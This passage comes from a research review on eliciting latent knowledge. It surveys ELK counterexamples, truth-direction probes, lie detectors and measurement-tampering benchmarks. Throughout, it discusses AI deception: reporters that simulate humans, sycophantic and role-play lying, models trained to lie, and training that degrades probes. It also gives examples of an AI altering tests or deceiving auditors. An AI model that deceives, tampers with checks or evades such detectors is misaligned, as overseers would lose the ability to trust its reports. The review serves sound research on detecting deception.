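The prize-winning entry by Sam Marks used continuity. In a hypothetical series of ten thefts, a fake screen goes up faster each time, until at the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. The translator answers that the diamond is gone every time, while the simulator gives that answer for the first nine thefts and changes it at the tenth, which is almost the same as the ninth. A penalty on sudden changes would catch this if similar events always produced similar activations, but they may not. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting "not" reverses the meaning with only a slight change in the activations.

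Abram Demski proposed testing a reporter by finding the smallest change to the predictor's state that turns the reporter's answer from "safe" to "stolen", rerunning the later computation, and checking whether the answers to other questions still make sense. With a translator, this would be like removing the diamond from the predictor's picture of the room. But a simulator could check one small part of the state for signs of interference and, if that part changed, describe an imagined theft with the answers a person would expect. The smallest change would then be to that part, so the test would reveal nothing about the diamond.

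Another family of winning proposals involved training reporters for a series of increasingly powerful predictors. The first predictor would be simple enough for translation to be easy, and each later reporter would be penalised only for its differences from the one before. If each predictor differs only slightly from the last, updating the translation should incur a smaller penalty than switching to a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center connects this with a common view among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because that takes only small updates.

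The objection is that a predictor can change gradually and still acquire an entirely new way of representing the world. It might first give a new method 1 per cent of the weight in its forecasts, then slowly rely on it more. Even at that small weight, the reporter needs a whole new dictionary to translate the method, and adding a simulator for that part may be easier. The reporter could then be honest about whatever the predictor represents in the old way and dishonest about the rest. This objection depends on how learning proceeds, so researchers could compare versions of a network saved during training to see whether new representations appear in this way.

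Some entrants proposed extrapolating from increasingly careful evaluators to a perfect one, much as *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* does. Even if developers label each answer with the evaluator's rank, the reporter may behave badly when given a rank that could never have appeared in the training data.

Most of these replies assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, as the Alignment Research Center often acknowledges. Where that is false, many of the counterexamples are no longer convincing. Some of the more elaborate ones also need extra assumptions. For example, one proposal was to compress the predictor's state until it could still be used to answer questions but no longer revealed what people would see. The Alignment Research Center accepted that this seemed to make things harder for a bad reporter, and wasn't sure that its own counterexample was computationally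 feasible.

### Which penalties looked most promising?

At first, Christiano and colleagues thought the core problem was finding any loss function that preferred the translator. By the end of their report, several penalties seemed to deal with the simplest version of the simulator, and they were no longer sure that any fundamental obstacle remained. They were most hopeful about penalties on computation and on using late results, combined with consistency checks. They thought it plausible, though less than 50 per cent likely, that improved versions would force even a typical bad reporter to learn how to translate. Imitative generalisation might then separate the translation from the shortcuts around it.

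Using consistency might also make the translator itself shorter. A reporter could store a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly, and search the predictor for something that fits, instead of spelling out which arrangements of particles are diamonds. But "whatever people would call a diamond" also fits these facts, so the search needs some way to exclude it.

Christiano and colleagues were most excited by the idea of examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. For example, people expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven. A translator's answers might meet this expectation because the predictor has a part for the diamond at each time and those parts are strongly connected, whereas a simulator's answers meet it because the simulator searches for a story that people would find consistent. If training could detect this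 difference, it could reward consistency that comes from the predictor and discount consistency that the reporter produces itself. But they couldn't say precisely what counts as a reason, and admitted the idea was vague.

Eliciting Latent Knowledge proposes that, if a powerful AI system had to be dealt with at short notice, developers should train many reporters with different data and different combinations of penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any one of them reported tampering. It advises against a majority vote because most of the reporters might be simulators. A lone warning that no person would have given is more likely to come from a translator. This reasoning fails if training rewards any of the reporters for raising alarms or for differing from the others. False alarms would also add up. If each of 20 reporters wrongly flagged 1 per cent of safe plans, independently of the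 others, together they would reject about 18 per cent of them.

Christiano and colleagues thought this combination might well work in practice when the main difficulty was ontology mismatch. They expected it to fail for large models that also learn or plan internally.

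## Do language models contain one signal of truth that a reporter can read?

If a language model represents truth in the same way across all topics, a linear probe could act as a direct translator. The probe's weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and w·h measures how far a set of activations h lies along it. Researchers call a direction that separates true statements from false ones a truth direction.

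A probe trained on statements that people can label would also work on other statements if the model represented truth along the same direction for both kinds, and if training found that direction instead of another that fitted the labels.

### A direction found without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method designed to work without labels. It relies on the logical rule that "Yes" and "No" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. They expected few features other than truth to follow this rule.

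For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they wrote one text that ended in "Yes" and one that ended in "No", and recorded the model's activations at the end of each. The texts differ in their last word and in which of them is true. To remove the effect of the last word, they subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and did the same for "No". A linear probe then gave a probability p⁺ that the "Yes" text was true and p⁻ that the "No" text was true. Training minimised the average, over all the questions, of

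[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises low confidence, because a probe that always gave 0.5 would make the first term zero. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 for both has a loss of 0.25. The final probability of "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 for the first probe.

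Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions, but left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the sets. CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer. Probes trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent, so the activations held a good deal of information that CCS missed.

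They also put wrongly answered questions before each real one, to lead the models into giving more wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This suggests that a probe can recover an answer that a model has but doesn't give. However, the result comes from one model, on questions that people can answer.

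The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". A probe that gave 0 to every true text and 1 to every false one would also have zero loss. Burns and colleagues used labels to score each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50 per cent. They suggest that conjunctions could replace the labels. If half of a set of unrelated statements are true, only about a quarter of the pairs joined by "and" will be true, so the end where most conjunctions fall should be the false one.

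### Random words and Alice's opinion

CCS depends on the claim that few features besides truth are consistent under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, 2023) proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions is consistent in this sense. For example, let f be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 if it doesn't, and set p⁺ = f and p⁻ = 1 − f. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could represent such a feature, or that training would find it.

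To see what training finds, Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and asked whether each was positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the other half. CCS then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. Many of its 50 training runs, which differed only in their random starting weights, produced a probe that identified the added word every time.

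In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her opinion of each one. The researchers had chosen these opinions at random, and CCS learned to predict them. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, and nearly half of the CCS probes still learned to predict her opinion when it differed from the right answer.

A probe that reads Alice's opinion is a small-scale human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have the same problem, because a model that can represent its own knowledge can also represent what someone else would think. They also found that CCS makes similar predictions to principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most. CCS therefore seems to find whichever feature is most prominent, which was only sometimes truth.

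### Probes that fail on negated sentences

Labels keep a probe from tracking random words, but it can still track other features that happen to coincide with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes and trained them on LLaMA 30B with labelled statements. The statements covered subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements, and hardly any contained a negation. The probes did well on scientific facts, a subject they hadn't trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of those facts, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

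| Accuracy (per cent) | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Negated facts | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated facts, after extra training | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |

About half the negated facts were true, so the probes in the second row did worse than guessing. A probe unaffected by the word "not" would have scored about 17 to 19 per cent, so the word must have had some effect on these probes' output. The extra training, which included the original versions of the facts and 550 labelled negations about companies, raised the probes' accuracy only slightly above chance.

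CCS did no better on this model, with 50 to 57 per cent accuracy. In two of the three layers, the probes got a low loss mainly by detecting which sentence of each pair contained the negation, even though the subtraction step was supposed to hide this.

Training on more negations would probably help, as Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge. Their deeper objection is that people can label only settled, unambiguous statements, and many properties coincide with truth on those statements. A probe might detect whether a statement is true and easy to verify online, accepted by the scientific community, or believed by a particular person. Researchers can add examples that separate some of these properties from truth, but separating all of them would require statements that nobody can label reliably.

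Logical consistency isn't enough to identify truth either. For any statement, the probability that it has the property "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it lacks this property add up to 1, just as the probabilities of truth and falsehood do. Checking more laws of probability would exclude some alternatives, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that this would still be far from enough to single out truth.

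### Four standards for belief

An accurate probe might not be reading what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them or trade on them.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards that a representation should meet to count as a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

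- **Accuracy:** The representation should be right about settled facts that the model has had the chance to learn. Beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well, and mostly false ones would not.
- **Coherence:** A high probability for "Paris is in France" should go with a low one for "Paris is not in France". Rephrasing a sentence should make no difference, and the same probe should work on compound sentences.
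- **Uniformity:** The same way of reading the representation should work for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** The model should rely on the representation when it works out what to write.

Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing its activations and checking whether its output changes. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsehood makes it recommend a newspaper instead, the model was probably using that representation.

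Uniformity matters most for a reporter used on cases nobody can check, because it has to read unlabelled subjects the way it learned to read labelled ones. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical standard, since a model could track truth piecemeal, in a way no simple probe could follow. Other researchers had already found different directions for positive and negative statements about the same cities, which was weak evidence against a single truth direction in current models.

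More recent work also treats belief as a matter of degree. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds little exact coherence in models' representations and measures how far a model departs from the laws of probability. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers beliefs from how models respond to different prompts. It concludes that the concept of belief helps predict how highly capable models behave in tasks such as screening for kidney disease and playing the bluffing game Werewolf. This answers some doubts about whether models have beliefs, but it helps less with knowledge that a model's behaviour doesn't reveal.

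### How negation changes from layer to layer

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) responded to the failure on negated sentences by proposing that models represent truth along two directions. One separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated. The other does so only for affirmative statements and gives reversed results for negated ones. The paper's classifier reached 94 per cent accuracy on simple statements and 95 per cent on more complex lies.

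Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the balance between these directions depends on the layer. They trained a separate linear probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then tested the probes on new statements, including negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. But in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, which means they almost always ranked false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

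A simplified calculation shows why. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose truth moves the activations by g × t along the general direction and by p × t × s along the one that depends on negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements has no reason to separate the two, so it weights each direction by how much it helps, g and p. Its score for a new statement is then

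g × gt + p × pts = (g² + p²s) × t

For affirmative statements this is (g² + p²) × t, which always has the right sign. For negated statements it is (g² − p²) × t, which has the wrong sign whenever p is larger than g. At layer 7, the direction that depends on negation accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10 per cent, so the sign should be wrong for negated statements. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33 per cent. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated.

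Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two directions at layer 12 reflect a stage in the model's processing, not a permanent feature of how it represents truth. So a developer could avoid this failure by choosing a later layer, but would need labelled negations to find out that the early layers were unsuitable.

Probes at a later layer still failed on harder statements. At layer 25, a probe trained to judge statements about how many of two cities were in a given country had an AUROC of only 0.57 when the list contained five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the information was present in a form that the first probe couldn't detect. For sums with several steps, even probes trained on similar sums did much worse than on single-step sums. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers, so the models, which had at most 9 billion parameters,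 may have failed to work out the harder sums.

### Kinds of truth and kinds of lying

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested transfer over a wider range of material in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They collected statements that were true or false by definition, as matters of fact, by logic or within a fictional world, along with descriptions of ethical and unethical behaviour. They added several existing tests of honesty and two new kinds of lying.

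For sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with an invented biography in which the user claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. For "expectation-inverted" lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user then expects false statements, they counted the true ones as lies.

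| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | The same domain | Above 0.95 |
| Ordinary kinds of truth | Either new kind of lying | About 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | Ordinary kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
| All domains together | Each domain | About as high as the best single-domain probe |

Probes transferred well among the five ordinary kinds of truth and to some of the existing honesty tests, but they were close to useless on the two new kinds of lying. In the expectation-inverted case, where the labels are the opposite of literal truth, they scored about 0.55. This fits neither a probe that tracked literal truth, which would have scored near 0, nor one that tracked whether the model was meeting the user's expectations, which would have scored near 1.

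The 0.28 in the third row probably has a simpler explanation. That probe learned from labels that marked true statements as lies, so it may have learned part of the ordinary truth signal in reverse. Flipping its answers would give an AUROC of 0.72.

The last row is the main evidence for a general direction, but the labels affect what that direction means. To score well on the expectation-inverted examples, the probe has to rate a false statement as honest when the user has asked for dishonesty. That may be a reasonable definition of honesty in a conversation, but the SmartVault's owner wants to know whether the diamond is there, regardless of what the system has been asked to say.

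### Why failed transfer leaves the question open

Ying and colleagues argue that earlier researchers drew too strong a conclusion when probes failed to transfer. A probe is one direction that fits its training data, and the model may contain a more general one that training didn't find. For example, a general truth direction existed at layer 7, but a probe trained only on affirmative statements mostly used another direction, which separated those statements better but reversed on negated ones. If the training data also included negated statements, that direction would no longer help, and training would favour the general one.

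They then trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what was left. The first five directions they found this way were at right angles to one another, and all did well across the domains. After removing the shared directions, they still found others that worked in a single domain and were close to chance elsewhere. They conclude that the activations contain both general and specialised truth directions.

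This is encouraging for a developer who has labels from every domain that matters, but ELK concerns domains without labels. The all-domain probe succeeded on sycophantic lying because its training data included labelled examples of it. When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on four ordinary kinds of truth together and tested it on sycophantic lying, its AUROC was only 0.62. A better direction existed, but nothing in that probe's training data distinguished it from the other directions that fitted the data.

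Even with labels from every known domain, we could not tell which direction to trust in a new one. Several directions do well on all of Ying and colleagues' domains, but they could disagree about a kind of case that none of the domains contains. More varied training data should still make a probe more likely to work in a new domain. Ying and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25 per cent of their accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred much better. They recommend training on the most varied data possible, but warn that new kinds of deception may still go undetected.

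They also found a measure that predicts almost exactly how well a probe will transfer. If a and b are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how they vary together, the measure is

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in transfer, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary angle between the probes. The ordinary angle is misleading because the activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 100, so two probes can differ greatly in ways that don't affect their scores. But b is trained on labels from the test domain, so the measure can be used to explain a failure on labelled cases but not to predict one where labels are missing.

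Finally, the general direction did poorly when Ying and colleagues tested whether the model uses it. They changed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along different truth directions while the model processed 1,024 factual questions. On average, specialised directions increased the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, and the general direction reduced it. Both effects were small, and the general direction may have mixed factual truth with sycophancy. But if the model doesn't rely on a direction, nothing in the model's own task keeps that direction accurate on new cases.

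### Changes of wording and role

Probes can also fail when the facts stay the same and only the presentation changes. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that representations of truth became less reliable after superficial changes to the input. This happened with every probing method, model family and dataset they used, even when a model usually answered correctly on a standard test.

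Poulis and colleagues studied one such change by comparing a bare statement with the same statement after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts about cities, the probes trained on the two versions pointed in almost unrelated directions, and a probe trained on bare statements did much worse on the other version in some layers. Adding a prompt like this could also improve transfer. Probes trained on two-step sums transferred only weakly to facts about cities when the statements were bare, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with any of the instructions the researchers tried. A developer can fix the wording of a prompt in advance, so a change in wording is easier to manage than an unfamiliar plan for the vault.

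*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on role-play. Three models played 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. Half of the 8,916 answers came from the characters and half from the models' default assistant. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant would normally say. To stop probes from simply detecting the character's instructions, the researchers also placed the assistant's true answers after those instructions. Many of the probes failed, especially when true answers followed a character's instructions.

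They then built three tests to find out what the probes were detecting, each of which set truth against another feature:

- In the test of likelihood, earlier examples rewarded wrong answers, so the model was more likely to give a false answer than a true one.
- In the test of a character's belief, the prompt gave the character a private false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to express it.
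- In the test of compliance, the prompt asked for an answer in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appeared as "(13)", which broke the instruction, and a wrong answer appeared as "[11]", which followed it.

Every existing probe failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe passed all three and separated true from false answers best in the role-play data. Its training set combined elementary facts with answers that conflicted with instructions, so following instructions no longer coincided with telling the truth. This is good evidence that better training data can remove a known confusion. However, von Klinski and colleagues designed the probe after seeing how the others failed, and a developer can't design examples against a confusion that nobody has noticed.

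### More capable models and models trained to lie

More capable models may represent truth more clearly. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 models ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But both probes did much worse on 13 models that had learned in training to say the opposite of what they believed. A detector that read the models' chains of thought did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used the chains of thought to verify what the models believed, which favoured cases where the belief was easy to read there.

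A probe for falsehood also misses deception that contains no false statement. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models can reliably mislead people this way. This is a more serious problem for a lie detector, which checks the model's own statements, than for a reporter, which answers the owner's question about the diamond. Both depend on the model continuing to represent the truth in a way the probe can read. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) shows that training a model against a probe can degrade the probe.

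## Do reporters trained on easy, trusted cases work on hard, untrusted ones?

Most of the experiments on truth directions trained a probe on one subject or kind of statement and tested it on another. The SmartVault's reporter has to generalize from easy cases to hard ones. Its owner can label the easy cases, where the forecast footage matches what is in the room, but needs answers about the hard cases, where the footage may be false. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to reproduce this problem on a small scale.

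### Alice and Bob

A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and makes systematic errors when it contains the name Bob. In the arithmetic questions, the prompt gives a name and an equation such as "12 + 34 = 46", and the model answers "True" or "False". It has learned to accept 46 when the name is Alice. When the name is Bob, it has learned to accept only the correct sum with its first digit raised by one, so it rejects 46 and accepts 56.

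Mallen and colleagues wrote 12 sets of two-choice questions on subjects such as cities, books, science and arithmetic. They fine-tuned eight models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each set separately, which gave 96 quirky models. They wanted to change the models as little as possible, so in most experiments they used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them.

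Each set of questions has its own measure of difficulty. For example, sums are ranked by the size of the smaller number, and questions about cities are ranked by population, with smaller cities counted as harder. Mallen and colleagues call the easiest quarter of the questions easy and the hardest quarter hard.

In the main experiment, they trained a linear probe on Alice's easy questions, with correct labels, and tested it on Bob's hard questions. Between training and testing, the questions get harder and the model's output stops following the truth. The probe never sees an example with Bob's name in it during training, just as the vault's owner has no labels for undetectable tampering.

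### Performance gap recovered

The probe's AUROC on Bob's hard questions is difficult to interpret by itself, because the model doesn't know all the answers. Mallen and colleagues therefore compare it with a floor and a ceiling:

performance gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, so it measures how well the model's untruthful answers happen to match the truth. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts, so it measures how well the model does when it answers truthfully. Both probes read the last layer. A reporter that only matches the floor recovers 0 per cent of the gap, and one that matches the ceiling recovers 100 per cent.

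On average, the floor was an AUROC of 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best type of probe recovered 75 per cent of the gap between them, which works out to an AUROC of about 0.79. This probe used logistic regression on the activations for the question followed by each of its two possible answers.

The probe's AUROC of 0.79 is 0.21 below a perfect score. About 0.13 of that gap lies above the ceiling, where the model's truthful answers also fall short. The probe lost the other 0.08 by learning from easy questions in a trusted context. The measure therefore partly separates errors due to gaps in the model's knowledge from errors due to the reporter, which Christiano's translation experiment could not easily do.

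When probes were trained on Alice's questions of every difficulty and tested with only the name changed, the best type recovered 89 per cent of the gap, so most of what the model knew was still readable when it answered falsely. A probe trained on correct labels for Bob's own questions reached an AUROC of about 0.862, against 0.867 for the equivalent probe in Alice's contexts, which confirms that hardly any of the information had disappeared. The probes trained on Alice's easy questions did worse because their training cases led them to a less suitable direction.

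A reporter that misranks a fifth of the pairs couldn't guard a diamond by itself. But Mallen and colleagues point out that a method can be useful without being more accurate than other sources of information, as long as its mistakes differ from theirs.

The average hides a wide spread. For the best type of probe, the results on six of the datasets were:

| Question | What Bob's answer depends on | Gap recovered (per cent) |
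|---|---|---|
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Whether the city lies east of Greenwich | 92 |
| Is this review positive or negative? | Whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words | 92 |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Whether the second contains a word such as "not" | 86 |
| Is this sum correct? | Whether the first digit is one too high | 81 |
| Is this subtraction correct? | Whether the first digit is one too high | 49 |
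| Is this the answer to a science question? | Whether the answer appears in an accompanying text | 40 |

The addition and subtraction tasks have the same kind of planted error and the same measure of difficulty, but the probe recovered much more of the gap on one than on the other. A developer couldn't have predicted this difference from the task descriptions.

Two other results are strongly negative but mean very little. The probe "recovered" −103 per cent of the gap on questions about regional capitals and −276 per cent on questions about who wrote a book. In both cases fine-tuning had failed to teach the model Bob's errors properly, so the floor and ceiling were almost equal. For capitals they were 0.89 and 0.93, so a probe that scored 0.85, only 0.04 below the floor, would get about −100 per cent. Mallen and colleagues averaged the AUROCs before calculating the overall percentage, which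 stops such cases from dominating it.

### Which layer and which probe

The probes' success depended on which layer they read. Probes on the middle layers usually gave the correct answer whichever name was in the prompt. In later layers, some probes instead gave the answer the model was about to output. This makes sense because the last layers prepare the next word, which is often wrong when the prompt names Bob.

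A developer has to choose a layer without checking the probe on Bob's questions. Mallen and colleagues propose using the earliest layer that does nearly as well as the best one on held-out training questions. Its AUROC must be at least 95 per cent as far above 0.5 as the best layer's. If the best layer scores 0.90, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88. The rule needs no labels from untrusted cases, but Mallen and colleagues adopted it partly because they had already seen middle layers do better on these models. Its success on these models is therefore weaker evidence than success on new models would be.

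In the reverse experiment, probes trained to predict Bob's answers in his contexts still predicted them in Alice's contexts, where the model answered correctly. So a direction can keep tracking the same thing when the model's output changes, even if that thing isn't the truth. Bob's answers follow simple rules, and the model may compute the relevant features, such as a city's longitude, regardless of whose name is in the prompt.

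Contrast-consistent search and a related unsupervised method did worse, each recovering about 54 per cent of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions. Their advantage, in principle, is that they can also learn from questions nobody can label. But when Mallen and colleagues trained them on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, recovery fell to 15 and 36 per cent.

Probes from these methods did have the advantage of rarely following the model's output, and those that did well on the training questions also tended to do well on Bob's. Supervised probes were less predictable, since two that did equally well in training could perform very differently on Bob's questions. Mallen and colleagues therefore suggest looking for a supervised method that also tends to ignore the context.

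Training details also mattered. Fine-tuning all the weights instead of using LoRA lowered the best probe's recovery from 76 to 69 per cent. In one model, Mistral 7B, using at least ten forms of prompt instead of one lowered the best probe's recovery only from 87 to 83 per cent, but recovery by contrast-consistent search fell from 67 per cent to about −1. Contrast-consistent search recovered 52 per cent when every prompt ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct.

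Recovery increased with the ability of the base model. That is encouraging, but all eight models are small by current standards, and the trend may not continue.

### A different kind of network

The quirky models were all transformers, which can look back at every earlier word in their input. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, repeated the experiment on Mamba, a recurrent network, which processes text in order and compresses what it has read into a state of fixed size. They compared a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model with a transformer of about the same size pretrained on the same text, and trained 11 quirky versions of each.

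They chose the layer by the same rule, so this also tested the rule on new models. A simple probe, whose direction runs from the average activations of false examples to the average of true ones, had an AUROC of 0.78 on Bob's hard questions in Mamba and 0.75 in the transformer. Ordinary logistic regression scored 0.76 and 0.69.

These figures need a floor and a ceiling too. The Mamba models' own answers had an average AUROC of about 0.59 on Bob's hard questions and 0.84 on Alice's. On that scale, the simple probe recovered about three-quarters of the gap, close to the earlier result for transformers. (The scale isn't quite the same, since Mallen and colleagues took their floor and ceiling from probes.)

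The average again hides some failures. On squaring, Mamba's own AUROC was 0.77 for Alice and 0.54 for Bob, but the probe scored only 0.52, so it recovered nothing. On multiplication, the probe scored 0.87, above the model's own 0.63 for Alice. The "ceiling" is therefore not a true limit on what a probe can read, and the model may represent an answer more clearly than it expresses it.

### A diamond in a Python list

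Quirky models have only two characters, and a visible name shows which one is answering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents a test closer to the SmartVault, in which no visible label marks the misleading cases. Measurement tampering means interfering with several measurements of an outcome so that the outcome looks good when it isn't. For example, an AI system might alter the tests that check its code instead of fixing the code.

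In one of the four datasets, the vault is a list in a short Python program, and it initially contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" then run some commands. Afterwards, the program measures the greatest shine and the greatest hardness of anything in the vault, and checks whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the protector rewrites the functions that report the shine and print the description. The robber then removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, so all three measurements indicate that the diamond is still there.

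Roger and colleagues divide the programs into two sets. In the trusted set, the measurements always match the truth. The untrusted set contains more complicated commands, and the measurements are sometimes wrong. They call a case a "real positive" if all the measurements are positive and the diamond is there, and a "fake positive" if they are all positive and it isn't. The 20,000 untrusted training programs divide as follows:

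| Measurements | Diamond | Number of programs |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | Present | 8,000 |
| All positive | Gone | 2,000 |
| All negative | | 7,000 |
| Some positive, some negative | | 3,000 |

The researchers first train a model, the predictor, to predict the measurements. They then try to turn it into a detector that scores real positives higher than fake ones. They can use the 5,000 trusted programs and the untrusted measurements, but not the truth about any untrusted program. A detector that had only learned to predict whether all three measurements are positive would be wrong about a fifth of the programs in the first two rows.

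The most direct method is to train a detector on the trusted set and hope that it tracks the diamond rather than the measurements. The best methods on the diamond programs also used the structure of the untrusted set. If the shine and hardness are right for a diamond but the printed description isn't, something has probably interfered with at least one of these measurements. Roger and colleagues therefore trained a probe to distinguish programs with inconsistent measurements from trusted ones, then used it on programs whose measurements were all positive. Its AUROC was 0.93. They trained another probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the theory that fake positives would look stranger than real ones. Its AUROC was 0.91.

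A third method changed how the predictor was trained, and reached 0.89. Roger and colleagues had designed it to keep the part of the computation that tracks the diamond while the part that tracks tampering decayed. But a version without a large part of that design scored 0.90, so they concluded that this mechanism was unlikely to explain the result. A method can do well on a benchmark for reasons its designers didn't intend, which makes it harder to extend its success to new cases.

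It is unclear how close these scores come to the best possible. Roger and colleagues say in one place that they are not close to the scores of a probe trained on the truth, and in another that they almost match them.

The other three datasets were harder:

- **Stories.** GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system that has to make a profit, and some of these systems plan to deceive the auditor instead. The probe for inconsistent measurements did best but was far from perfect. Probes trained on the trusted stories had AUROCs well below 0.5, so they tended to rate the fake successes above the real ones.
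- **Text properties.** Another model rewrites a text according to a list of conditions, and the detector has to work out whether the last condition applied. The same probe beat the simple methods but didn't come close to a probe trained on the truth.
- **Program correctness.** A program can pass its tests and still be wrong. For instance, a function that doubles its first number passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 but can't add. No method did significantly better than the simplest ones.

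In the last failure, the predictor probably had little knowledge of the program's faults to elicit, so the failure may have little to do with honesty. The predictor's AUROC for which tests a program would pass was only 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the measurements in the diamond programs.

The predictor also may not have understood the diamond programs. Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters, and the models predicted the measurements almost as well as before. They took this as a hint that the models were mostly finding patterns in the data rather than relying on knowledge of Python. The detectors also did about as well on the altered programs, so their high scores may show little about how a reporter would work on a model that understands what it predicts.

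The results for the stories are the most worrying for a reporter trained only on trusted cases. It fitted correct labels, but some feature that accompanied success in the trusted stories accompanied deception in the others. The better methods avoided this by using evidence of failed tampering. Roger and colleagues think such evidence makes measurement tampering easier to detect than other latent knowledge, since an attempt that falsifies only some of the measurements makes them contradict each other. But a search that selects only successful plans would leave fewer contradictions to learn from, and nobody in these experiments was trying to evade the detector.

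### When the truth and the output coincide

Mallen and colleagues noticed an ambiguity in their training data. When Alice's name is in the prompt, the model's output matches the correct answer, so the labels can't show whether a probe has learned to predict the correct answer or the output. Labels can similarly fail to distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, but there the alternative to the correct answer is a person's belief instead of the model's output.

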